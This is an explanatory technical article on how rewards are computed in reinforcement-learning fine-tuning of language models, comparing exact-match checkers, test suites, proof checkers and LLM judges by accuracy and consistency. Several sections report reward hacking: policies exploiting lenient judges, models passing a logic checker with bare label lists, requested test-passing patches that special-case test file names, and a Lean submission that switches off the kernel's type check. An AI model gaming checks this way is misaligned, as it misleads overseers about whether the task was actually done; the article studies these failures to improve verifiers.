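# LLM judges and deterministic verifiers as rewards in reinforcement learning: accuracy, consistency and training stability

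## What does the reward do, and what can compute it?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. In the earlier stages, the model learns by imitation, predicting the next piece of a text that somebody else wrote. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with high rewards more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. It doesn't need a written solution to copy. A maths problem with a known final answer is enough, because the policy can find a route to that answer by trial and error.

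The drawback of this convenience is that the algorithm uses the reward as given, whether or not it is correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm described below, acknowledges that methods of this family fully "TRUST" the reward signal, and that no signal can be fully trusted on very hard tasks. In PRM800K, a collection of reasoning steps that trained annotators marked by hand, about 20% of the marks are wrong. If a scoring procedure rewards something its designers did not want, the policy will tend to produce more of it.

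Developers mostly compute the reward in one of three ways. An exact-match rule compares the final answer with a reference answer. Structured verification parses or executes the answer, for instance by running code against tests. An LLM judge is a second language model prompted with grading instructions.

### One update, step by step

The algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It starts from a prompt, say a maths problem. The policy answers the problem several times, and because it draws each word with some randomness, the answers differ. One complete answer is a response, and the responses to one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used 16. A verifier, meaning any program or model that scores responses for the reward, then gives each response *i*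 a reward $r_i$, and GRPO turns the $G$ rewards of the group into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token (a word or part of a word) in the response receives that advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely. A clipping rule limits the update by removing the incentive to push a response's probability beyond a set ratio. A penalty, the KL term, also limits it by growing as the policy moves away from a reference copy of itself. The process then repeats with new prompts.

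Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times and gets it right three times, so the rewards are three 1s and five 0s. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. When rewards are only 0 or 1 and *k* of *G* responses are correct, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, which here is $\sqrt{15}/8 \approx 0.484$. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero because the mean is subtracted from each reward.

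The standard deviation turns out to measure more than the spread of the marks. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one prompt equals this standard deviation multiplied by a direction, the one that leads from the wrong responses towards the correct ones. (They set the clipping and the KL term aside.) For a group of eight the formula gives:

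| Correct responses out of 8 | Advantage of each correct response | Advantage of each wrong response | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none in group | 0 |

In the top and bottom rows, the formula gives 0/0. Implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator or set the advantages to zero directly. Either way the advantages are zero, so the policy does not change except through any KL term. If the policy solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* responses get the same reward is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the policy solves the problem half the time, and about 66% when it solves it one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates,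 Bay and Yearick put the share of groups with identical rewards at 44% for groups of eight.

Graded rewards can also fail to distinguish some of the responses in a group. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) gives the example of a group whose rewards are six scores of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The group still provides a training signal, but 15 of its 28 pairs of responses are tied, and GRPO gives both members of a tied pair the same advantage. Advantages depend only on differences within the group, so a verifier that added 0.2 to all eight scores would not change any of them.

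### One response, three verifiers

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes an example on which the procedures give different results. The question is which component in a diagram of a coal-fired power plant uses coal and water to make steam, and the reference answer is "Boiler". The response comes from a set of deliberately bad answers that the team at Huawei made to test its reward. It discusses fuel, combustion and phase change at length but never names the boiler, referring instead to "the main heat exchange vessel of the system", and it ends by saying that the exact label depends on the schematic.

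An exact-match rule looks for a final answer in an agreed place, standardises details such as spacing and capitals, and compares the result with the reference. This response contains no final answer, so the reward is 0. A looser rule that searched the whole response for the word "boiler" would also return 0. For school maths problems, the verifier in *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for the later stages of language-model training, extracted the last number in the response, compared it with the answer key, and gave a reward of 10 for a match and 0 otherwise. Such a rule needs a short reference answer that can be written in only a few ways, and a policy that puts its answer where the rule searches. *DeepSeek-R1* asked the model to put its final answer inside a box.

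Many questions do not meet the first condition. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined real exam questions and found that 60.3% of the mathematical ones had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could check. Across a wider mix of subjects, the figure was 45.4%.

Structured verification replaces the answer key with a schema, a test suite or a proof checker. For competition programming, *DeepSeek-R1* ran the policy's code against predefined test cases. *Tulu 3* had a small function for each type of formatting instruction, which checked whether the response obeyed it. *From Numbers to Judgment* (2026), on training small models to analyse European property companies, required every answer as a set of named fields in JSON, a standard data format, and scored it as

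$$S = \mathbf{1}[\text{output is valid}] \times \sum_j w_j s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the score of field *j*, between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_j$ add up to 1. Numbers get a fixed tolerance and categories an exact match after the code has resolved known aliases. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two fields, a response that gets only the first one right earns 0.6, and a response that gets both right but leaves out a bracket earns nothing. The boiler response, being an essay, would also earn nothing.

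That strictness is awkward for tasks where the policy should write prose. For these, Yu and colleagues use a language model to read the response and fill in a call to a checking function, in this case with whatever component the response names. Ordinary code then compares that value with the target. The extracting model gets neither the target nor the diagram, because it might copy the answer from the target, or work it out from the diagram and attribute it to the response. For the boiler response, the model extracted an empty string, and the code returned 0. This reward is a hybrid, because the comparison is deterministic but the language model may extract different strings from the same response.

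The LLM judge of Yu and colleagues, which did see the reference answer, gave the same response full marks. Its stated rationale was that, although the response never uses the word "boiler", the description matches what a boiler does.

Su and colleagues give the judge the question, the last step of the response and the reference answer. They instruct it to compare the final output with the reference, treat unclear or incomplete solutions as incorrect, and reply only YES or NO. The reward is 1 for YES and 0 for NO. The wording of the prompt is part of the verifier, because a judge that followed the instruction about incomplete solutions would have marked the boiler response incorrect. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a version for tasks with no reference answer, in which the judge receives a single criterion and replies True or False. In both versions, the formula defines the verdict as a sample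 from the judge's probability distribution, so the reward is a random draw. Exact-match rules involve no such sampling, and test suites usually don't either.

The average gap is smaller than the one in the boiler case. Yu and colleagues also scored 250 responses that discussed a problem but withheld the final answer. The verdicts wrongly gave credit to 11.5% of these when the code made the comparison and 15.1% when the language model decided everything. On ordinary responses, the two set-ups were about equally accurate, at 95.0% and 95.3% respectively.

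Training can require millions of verdicts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first of the models in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper, trained for 10,400 steps with 512 responses per step, or about 5.3 million responses to score. String comparison takes almost no time even at that scale. Test suites take as long as the programs take to run, and somebody has to write the tests. A judge requires a call to a language model for every response, or for every criterion if it marks them one at a time. *Silence the Judge* (2026) compared training times on two sets of maths problems, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Training ran about twice as fast as with the judge when the reward was computed from the policy's own internal states. Rule-based checking took about as little time as that method, so the calls to GPT-4o account for most of the difference.

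A judge may also need its own training. Before training, the model that Yu and colleagues used got every criterion of a response right only 51.9% of the time. After reinforcement learning on about 18,000 marked examples, it did so 87.3% of the time. But using a judge saves the work of putting questions and answers into a format that a program can read.

### Wrong verdicts and unsteady verdicts

A false positive occurs when the verifier rewards a wrong response, as it did when it gave the boiler response full marks. A false negative occurs when it rejects a correct one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives a simple example of a false negative, in which a string-matching rule rejects "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2". The false-positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the verifier rewards, and the false-negative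 rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects.

The two rates have different denominators, which matters on hard problems. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and the verifier has a false-positive rate of 10%, then 9.5% of all responses are wrong but rewarded, nearly twice the share that are correct.

Both terms assume an intended verdict, which the designer chooses. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning is a true positive if the aim is correct answers and a false positive if the aim is sound reasoning.

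Accuracy is agreement with the intended verdict, and consistency is whether the verifier gives the same verdict when it scores the same response again. The rule that rejects "0.5" is perfectly consistent, so it will make the same mistake throughout training. Judges with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time. The first always gets the same 10% of responses wrong, while the second has an independent 10% chance of error each time it scores any response. The first never contradicts itself, but two verdicts from the second on the same response disagree 18% of the time. Measuring accuracy requires a trusted label, usually from a person, whereas measuring consistency requires only a second run. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* measures the two separately.

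### Learned rewards, then rules, then judges

*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO with rewards from a learned reward model rather than directly from rules. The reward model was a network trained to output a score, using examples labeled by a rule that checked the final answer. One attraction was that it could grade responses by degree. But as the policy changed, the old reward model might no longer be good enough to supervise it, so *DeepSeekMath* also experimented with retraining the reward model during policy training.

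*Tulu 3* dropped the reward model from this stage in November 2024 and named the resulting method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It trained on 29,946 prompts, half maths problems with an answer key and half instructions with a checking function. It also tested adding a reward model's scores to the verifier's, but only on one maths dataset. The verifier alone did better there, and the extra scores seemed mostly to add noise.

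Two months later *DeepSeek-R1* made the approach famous. With rule-based rewards alone, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. According to the paper, DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because they are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the pipeline. Reward hacking means that the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek had no rule to apply to general requests, so it used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking.

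DeepSeek's warning concerned networks trained to output a score, so it applies to prompted judges by analogy at best, although Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response consisting of a single colon. Researchers turned to judges because of the tasks they were training on. Su and colleagues used reference-based judging in medicine, economics, psychology and other subjects where answers can be whole phrases. Other groups had judges mark responses against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria, and *Grad2Reward* cites four such papers from 2025.

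Training now often uses both rules and judges on a single task. Code could check 61% of the criteria in the data Yu and colleagues used to train their scoring model, and the judge had to mark the rest. Yue and Vance (2026) write in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* that where no answer key exists, developers use a judge in the hope that its knowledge will pass to the policy. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or abstain, and across 814 runs the grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

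## How often are deterministic verifiers wrong?

Deterministic verifiers always give the same response the same score, but that score can be wrong every time. Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, checks whether two mathematical answers are equal. Suppose the reference answer is `\frac{1}{2}`, which means one half in LaTeX, the notation most models use for mathematics. If the policy writes exactly that, the library accepts it, but Xin found in *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) that two configurations of the library reject the answer if the policy adds a full stop.

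A deterministic verifier is consistent only while its software stays the same. Xin used the same version of one parsing component throughout the audit because the component's behaviour differs between versions.

### How an answer checker fails

An exact-match rule can make errors when it extracts the final answer, normalises it, or tests whether the result is equivalent to the reference.

Extraction fails when the program misses an answer that is present. Many training prompts ask for the final answer inside LaTeX's `\boxed{}` command. Xin passed correct answers in that form to three checkers without extracting them first. Math-Verify's default configuration accepted 75.1% of them, the same library set to read plain expressions accepted 8.0%, and a string-cleaning program descended from the *DeepSeekMath* code accepted none. When the words "The answer is" preceded a correct answer, acceptance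 ranged from 28.2% to 48.9%. Xin does not count these as defects, since a function for comparing answers need not also find them. But a checker that doesn't match the code around it can give correct answers zero reward without any error message. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding from *Tulu 3* that answer extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

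Normalisation should prevent errors caused by the full stop, stray spaces, line breaks and commands such as `\dfrac`, which prints the same fraction in larger type. For Math-Verify's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the wrong rejections that Xin counted. Better string cleaning alone seems enough to fix most of these failures, although an earlier explanation blamed the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

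The equivalence test can compare strings, compare numbers within a tolerance, or use a computer-algebra program to try to show that two expressions are equal. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of correct answers that a rule-based checker rejected. One question asks for the number of points where the diagonals of an *n*-sided polygon cross. The reference is $C_n^4$, the number of ways to choose four corners out of *n*, and the response was the same number written out as $n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)/24$. The other asks for an angle. The reference is $\pi/4$, in radians, and the response was 45°.

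This stage can also accept wrong answers. Xin built a reference checker that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then symbolic algebra. The numerical comparison accepts any answer within 0.01% of the reference, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. When Xin tested answers that were off by one, the checker accepted all of them for references of 10,000 or more and none for smaller references. Its average false-positive rate of 16.0% therefore depends only on how many of the test answers were large. The other three checkers rejected every off-by-one answer.

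### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on real responses. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets used in reinforcement learning, collected responses from several models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. They compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 1,000 examples and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

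They report precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct, and recall, the share of correct responses that the checker accepts (1 minus the false-negative rate). The table shows recall on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first four datasets cover mathematics, and WebInstruct-Verified covers other fields such as physics and finance.

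| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The checkers' precision was at least 0.99 in mathematics and at least 0.98 on WebInstruct-Verified, so an answer they accept nearly always matches the reference. However, outside mathematics, two of the three reject more than half of the correct answers.

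A checker with a precision of 0.99 can have a false-positive rate above 1%, because precision also depends on how often the policy is right. If 800 of 1,000 responses are correct and the checker has a recall of 0.88, it accepts 704 correct responses. It also accepts about 7 of the 200 wrong ones, which is a false-positive rate of 3.5%.

Recall also fell as the models got stronger. Math-Verify's recall averaged 0.92 on the reasoning models, lower than on weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to more complex questions, which only the stronger models can solve and whose answers are harder to match by rule. If they are right, a checker that looks adequate at the start of a project may reject more correct answers as the policy improves.

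A much larger audit looked only at rejected responses. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in Big-Math four times, and scored the answers with Prime Verifier, a rule-based checker common in training frameworks. They kept the 226,000 rejected responses that contained a boxed answer. Two other language models then checked each one, and the team counted a response as correct only if both models marked it correct. By that count, 87,000 of the rejections, or 38.5%, were mistakes. A manual review of 200 of the 87,000 found one that Prime Verifier had been right to reject.

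The 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of all model-generated responses. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct responses that were rejected, is considerably lower. Four responses to each of about 250,000 problems make about a million responses. If nearly all of those outside the 226,000 were correct and accepted, the 87,000 wrong rejections are about 10% of the correct responses. This rough estimate is close to what Huang and colleagues found in mathematics.

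The most common cause of mistaken rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference answer, followed by formatting and then by differences in notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other. On problems from a collection of Chinese school mathematics, more than half of the rejections were mistaken. Xu et al. and Huang et al. both report better training results when a language model rechecks the answers that the rule rejected.

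### One library, two sets of verdicts

Xin tested checkers without needing labels. The audit rewrote 4,990 reference answers using 43 fixed recipes. Most recipes preserve the meaning, for example by adding a space or turning a fraction into an equal one, so a checker that rejects the rewritten answer has made an error. Other recipes, such as adding one to a number, produce answers that must be wrong. Xin collected 307,420 verdicts this way and scored each checker only on the kinds of answer it is meant to handle.

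| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Verdict returned |
|---|---|---|
| String cleaner from the *DeepSeekMath* line | 95.2% | 100% |
| Exact match, then numerical, then symbolic | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX configuration | 79.9% | 100% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 100% |

The two configurations of Math-Verify gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged, so a paper that reports only the library's name omits a detail that could change its results. The three-step checker never rejected an equivalent answer, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them and returned no verdict. If the training code records a crash as 0, the policy loses the reward just as it would if the answer had been rejected.

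These percentages come from a stress test in which every rewrite appears equally often, unlike in real responses. This probably helps explain why Math-Verify accepted only 79.9% of correct answers here, compared with 88% to 95% in Huang and colleagues' mathematics datasets. Xin also created 2,000 of the reference answers to cover forms that are rare in existing datasets, such as sets and intervals. Without those answers, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3%.

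### The physics checker that missed 70%

The lowest recall comes from a benchmark whose designers chose to train on the rule anyway. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *StudyBench*, test how well models learn from physics textbooks. Their checker is fairly elaborate, with a different rule for each of nine types of answer, among them numbers, equations, intervals and short phrases. When the rule rejects an answer, a language model looks at it again with the reference solution at hand. They analysed 24 attempts by an 8-billion-parameter model at each of 280 olympiad sub-problems, which makes 6,720 verdicts:

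| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Rule accepts | 739 | 0 (assumed) |
| Rule rejects | 1,753 | 4,228 |

The rule accepted 739 of the 2,492 answers that the two stages together counted as correct, a recall of 29.65%. It did almost as well as the judge on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The answers it missed were rearranged equations, physical constants under another name, numbers within an acceptable tolerance, and differently worded phrases with the same meaning.

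The table relies on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues never sent the 739 accepted answers to the judge, so the zero in the top row and the resulting precision of 1 are assumed rather than measured. Huang and colleagues' precision figures make this assumption plausible, though they are for other checkers. The recall also assumes that the judge was right about the 1,753 answers it recovered. If half of those were wrong, the rule's recall would be about 46%, still far below anything in the mathematics data.

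Chen and colleagues use the judge for the leaderboard but only the rule for reinforcement learning, because the policy might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. On these olympiad problems, the rule would reward only 11% of the attempts, although 37% were correct by the combined verdict. The models train on textbook exercises, however, where the rule may miss fewer correct answers.

### Tests that wrong programs pass

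A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. How the program is written does not matter, so most of the formatting problems disappear. However, the suite covers only the inputs someone thought to include.

MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled 16 programs per exercise from a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model and ran both sets of tests on them. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the extended ones. On 143 of the 216 exercises that Zhang could compare, every program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

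But some of the extended tests are faulty too. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests during training but failed the extended ones, and found that only 47.6% were wrong. Most of the rest were adequate programs that failed because of a wrong extended test, an input the exercise did not allow, a different output convention, or a time limit. Zhang's first set of audit rules had put the share of wrong programs at 68.8%, which fell as Zhang added rules to exclude such cases. For two other models, the final shares were 45.4% and 62.8%. Passing a short test suite but failing a longer one is therefore weak evidence that any single program is wrong.

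For larger programs, most of the evidence concerns SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code and must write a patch, which counts as working if it passes the project's tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches for 49 of these tasks that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the project's own fix. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks. One of its patches set certain database variables only for the exact file names in the test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8%, or on 32.0% when it could not see part of the real fix.

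Gupta and Joshi quote 28.5% from an earlier version of the same study. Rajan revised the figure after finding that, on three of the tasks, the patches counted as wrong were the correct fix. The revised rates still include every patch that behaves differently from the project's fix, though such a patch may be valid. Counting only patches that behave differently on an input mentioned in the bug report lowers the rates to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

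Attacks show that a test suite can accept a wrong patch, but they reveal little about how often this happens when nobody is attacking it. Rajan estimated the rate using a published set of 5,016 solution attempts, all selected as training data because they passed the tests. The audit ran 873 patches whose text differed from the project's fix, and 19.4% of them behaved differently from that fix on an input from the bug report. A language model reviewed these cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. The rate ranges from 6.4% to 10.5%, depending on how the model's verdicts are combined with those of a second model. No person labelled the cases, which is a weakness of the audit. Two other public training sets gave rates of 5.4% and 2.3%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that between one in forty and one in ten rewards went to a wrong patch, a higher error rate than that of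 the answer checkers in mathematics.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests can also be too strict, sometimes because someone tried to fix tests that were too loose. Rajan had a language model write additional tests to block the successful attacks. Of the 105 that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the project's own correct fix. Typical mistakes were using a wrong import path and asserting the opposite of the documented behaviour. Running each new test on the reference solution first is an easy way to catch this error, if that solution is right.

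Tests written by human programmers have this problem too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details. For instance, one suite imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that were not in the description. For example, one task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

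These were the hard tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If all the other tasks were sound, 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. Language-model agents under human supervision marked 27.4% of the tasks as broken, and human engineers marked 34.1%. Tests that check too little were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers. The other faults, such as overly strict tests and missing or misleading instructions, mostly make correct work fail.

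On these numbers, tests look more likely to reject good work than to accept bad work, the reverse of what Rajan's audits suggest. The difference comes at least partly from the sampling. OpenAI looked for the causes of failure in tasks a model had failed or in records of failed attempts, while Rajan looked for wrong patches among those that passed. When Rajan attacked SWE-Bench Pro V2, a version of the benchmark released after 404 hours of engineering repairs, the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks still accepted a bad patch. One test suite can easily make both errors, for example if it requires a particular function name but calls the function on only two inputs.

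### Fields, rules and proofs

Measured error rates for schema and field checks are scarcer. The best measurements come from another of Rajan's audits, on scientific tasks where a model submits data such as fitted parameters or a reconstructed map. The audit took correct outputs for 40 tasks and made 780 damaged versions by scaling the numbers, shuffling rows and replacing values with "not a number" markers. For 35 tasks, the grader accepted no clearly wrong output beyond its stated precision. Four graders accepted values that were too far off. The remaining grader checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. Its task also asked where each optimum lay, but the grader gave full marks to an output with every location blanked out.

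A program that encodes written rules can be wrong because a rule is missing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies decisions that follow a fixed rulebook, which a program can apply to every possible case. An out-of-date version of the program that lacked one rule decided 10.1% of 124,416 cases wrongly. The rest of its logic was intact, so its decisions on the other 90% of cases would not have revealed the missing rule.

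Proof checkers are the strictest of these programs. In Lean, the most widely used one in this work, a small core program called the kernel verifies every step of a proof. The kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. For example, if the problem is to prove a property of certain numbers, the formal version might accidentally require them to be both prime and divisible by six. No such numbers exist, so any claim about them is true, and a one-line proof will pass.

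Gupta and Joshi summarise an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reports 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some are empty statements or loopholes in the surrounding software, which let models score without solving anything, and others are statements that nobody could prove. These are counts of possible faults, so they can't be converted into an error rate. Gupta and Joshi also describe a system that automatically translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct and 15.5% were wrong, and the errors probably arose in the translation.

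The software around the kernel can also fail. Rajan describes a Lean task that accepted an invalid proof because the submission included a custom command that switched off the kernel's type check.

### Which way the errors lean

Whether a verifier tends to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones depends mostly on what it checks. An answer checker's rules usually cover only some of the correct ways to write an answer, so it rejects the others, producing false negatives. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, because that answer would have to happen to match the reference or fall within a tolerance.

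A partial check, such as whether a response passes three tests or has the right number of rows, accepts correct responses but also many wrong ones. The same applies to a check on a proxy, a property that usually accompanies the intended one. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a logic benchmark where the model should discover a general rule. The checker tests only whether the model labels the given cases correctly, so a model can pass by submitting a list of labels without any rule, and some models have learned to do this.

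Gupta and Joshi reach much the same conclusion from their 58 studies, and add that it matters who wrote the checker. When tests written by language models are wrong, it is mostly because they reject correct solutions. OpenAI's audits suggest that the same can be true of tests that human programmers wrote for one patch. Those tests check only part of what a solution should do, and also enforce requirements that nobody stated.

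The evidence for this pattern is more uneven than the error rates suggest, because most of these studies looked mainly at one kind of error. Xu and colleagues re-examined only rejected answers, and Chen and colleagues assumed that every accepted answer was right, so neither could have found many false positives. Zhang and Rajan examined mostly accepted programs, so they had less chance of finding false negatives. Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same responses and found a very clear tendency to reject correct answers, but their data consist of questions with short reference answers.

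The direction of a verifier's errors also depends on the aim of training. If the aim is sound reasoning, the final answer is only a partial check. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, a verifier that looked only at the decision chose wrongly between faithful and unfaithful explanations of it 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

### When the reference answer is wrong

All the checkers discussed so far compare a response with something that people or models wrote beforehand, which can also be wrong. The precision of 0.99 that Huang and colleagues report does not account for such errors, because GPT-4o labeled answers by whether they matched the reference, so a match with a wrong reference counted as correct.

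A wrong reference answer causes both kinds of error, because the checker rejects every correct response to that question and rewards any response that makes the same mistake as the reference. The problem remains even if the comparison is made more accurate or is done by a language model instructed to follow the reference, like the judge in *StudyBench*.

The rate of such errors varies widely between datasets, and the available figures measure different things. Xu and colleagues found three questions with wrong reference answers during their audit, though they were not looking for them. Gupta and Joshi collect higher figures from other studies. About 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, contained errors, and 62% of a sample of database query tasks had annotation errors. To study the effect of bad labels, Zhu and Kang assembled a set of answers that a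 model had supposedly got wrong, and 16.4% of them were correct. Some had been marked wrong because the reference answer was incomplete and others because an equivalence check failed, so the figure doesn't measure errors in the reference answers alone.

In code, the reference can also fail to match the task. Among the patches that Rajan's reviewing model judged harmless, 15 followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did. Tests derived from the reference fix might have rejected them. The only remedy for wrong references that Gupta and Joshi found in the studies they surveyed was to verify the labels again.

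## How closely do LLM judges match human labels?

An LLM judge can accept many correct answers that a string comparison rejects, but it can also give full marks to an essay that leaves out a required point. To measure how often each happens, researchers have people mark a sample of responses and compare the judge's verdicts with theirs. Many published agreement rates are close to 90%, but the judges behind them make quite different errors, and on some samples a program that rejected every response would score nearly as well.

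### Measures of agreement

Comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels gives four counts: correct responses that the judge accepts (true positives, TP) or rejects (false negatives, FN), and wrong responses that it accepts (false positives, FP) or rejects (true negatives, TN). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label. Precision is TP/(TP + FP). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is TP/(TP + FN). The true-negative rate, TN/(TN + FP), is 1 minus the false-positive rate.

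Youden's J combines the two rates:

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} + \text{true-negative rate} - 1$$

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss. If the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, J also equals the average reward for correct responses minus the average reward for wrong ones.

Cohen's kappa adjusts accuracy for lucky agreement:

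$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the human each accept a response.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct responses and rejects 80% of wrong ones, and it marks 1,000 responses. The results depend heavily on how many of the 1,000 are correct:

| Correct responses | Correct and accepted | Wrong but accepted | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa | J |
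|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 20 | 0.98 | 93.5% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 475 | 100 | 0.83 | 87.5% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 95 | 180 | 0.35 | 81.5% | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The judge is equally good in every row, but J is the only measure that stays the same. When the policy solves one problem in ten, almost two thirds of the rewards go to wrong responses. The policy would learn nothing from a judge that rejected every response, yet that judge would be 90% accurate on the same sample, compared with 81.5% for this one.

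*D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this from building programming tasks out of scientific software. A language model wrote scripts to check solutions, and the paper compares these scripts with hand-written ones on 424 solutions. Scripts from a single simple prompt gave the right verdict 86.1% of the time, even though they rejected every correct solution. A more careful procedure raised accuracy only to 87.5%, but its scripts accepted 66.1% of the correct solutions and rejected 91.0% of the wrong ones, so J rose from 0 to 0.57.

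### Judges in working systems

Few teams that train with an LLM judge publish a check of its verdicts against human labels, and the published checks are small. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to find and use software tools. Its judge, Qwen3-235B, gives three verdicts on each attempt: whether the answer completes the task (quality), whether its claims match what the tools returned (faithfulness), and whether the tools returned enough evidence (utility). On 100 attempts, the judge agreed with human labels on 89% of the verdicts for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility.

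The policy gets the full answer reward only if all three verdicts are favourable, so an error on any one of them can change the reward. Given the three percentages, the judge got all three verdicts right on between 53 and 81 of the 100 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable, but they don't report whether its errors were too lenient or too harsh, or how many attempts deserved a favourable verdict. If 89 of the 100 answers were good, a judge that approved every answer would also have scored 89%.

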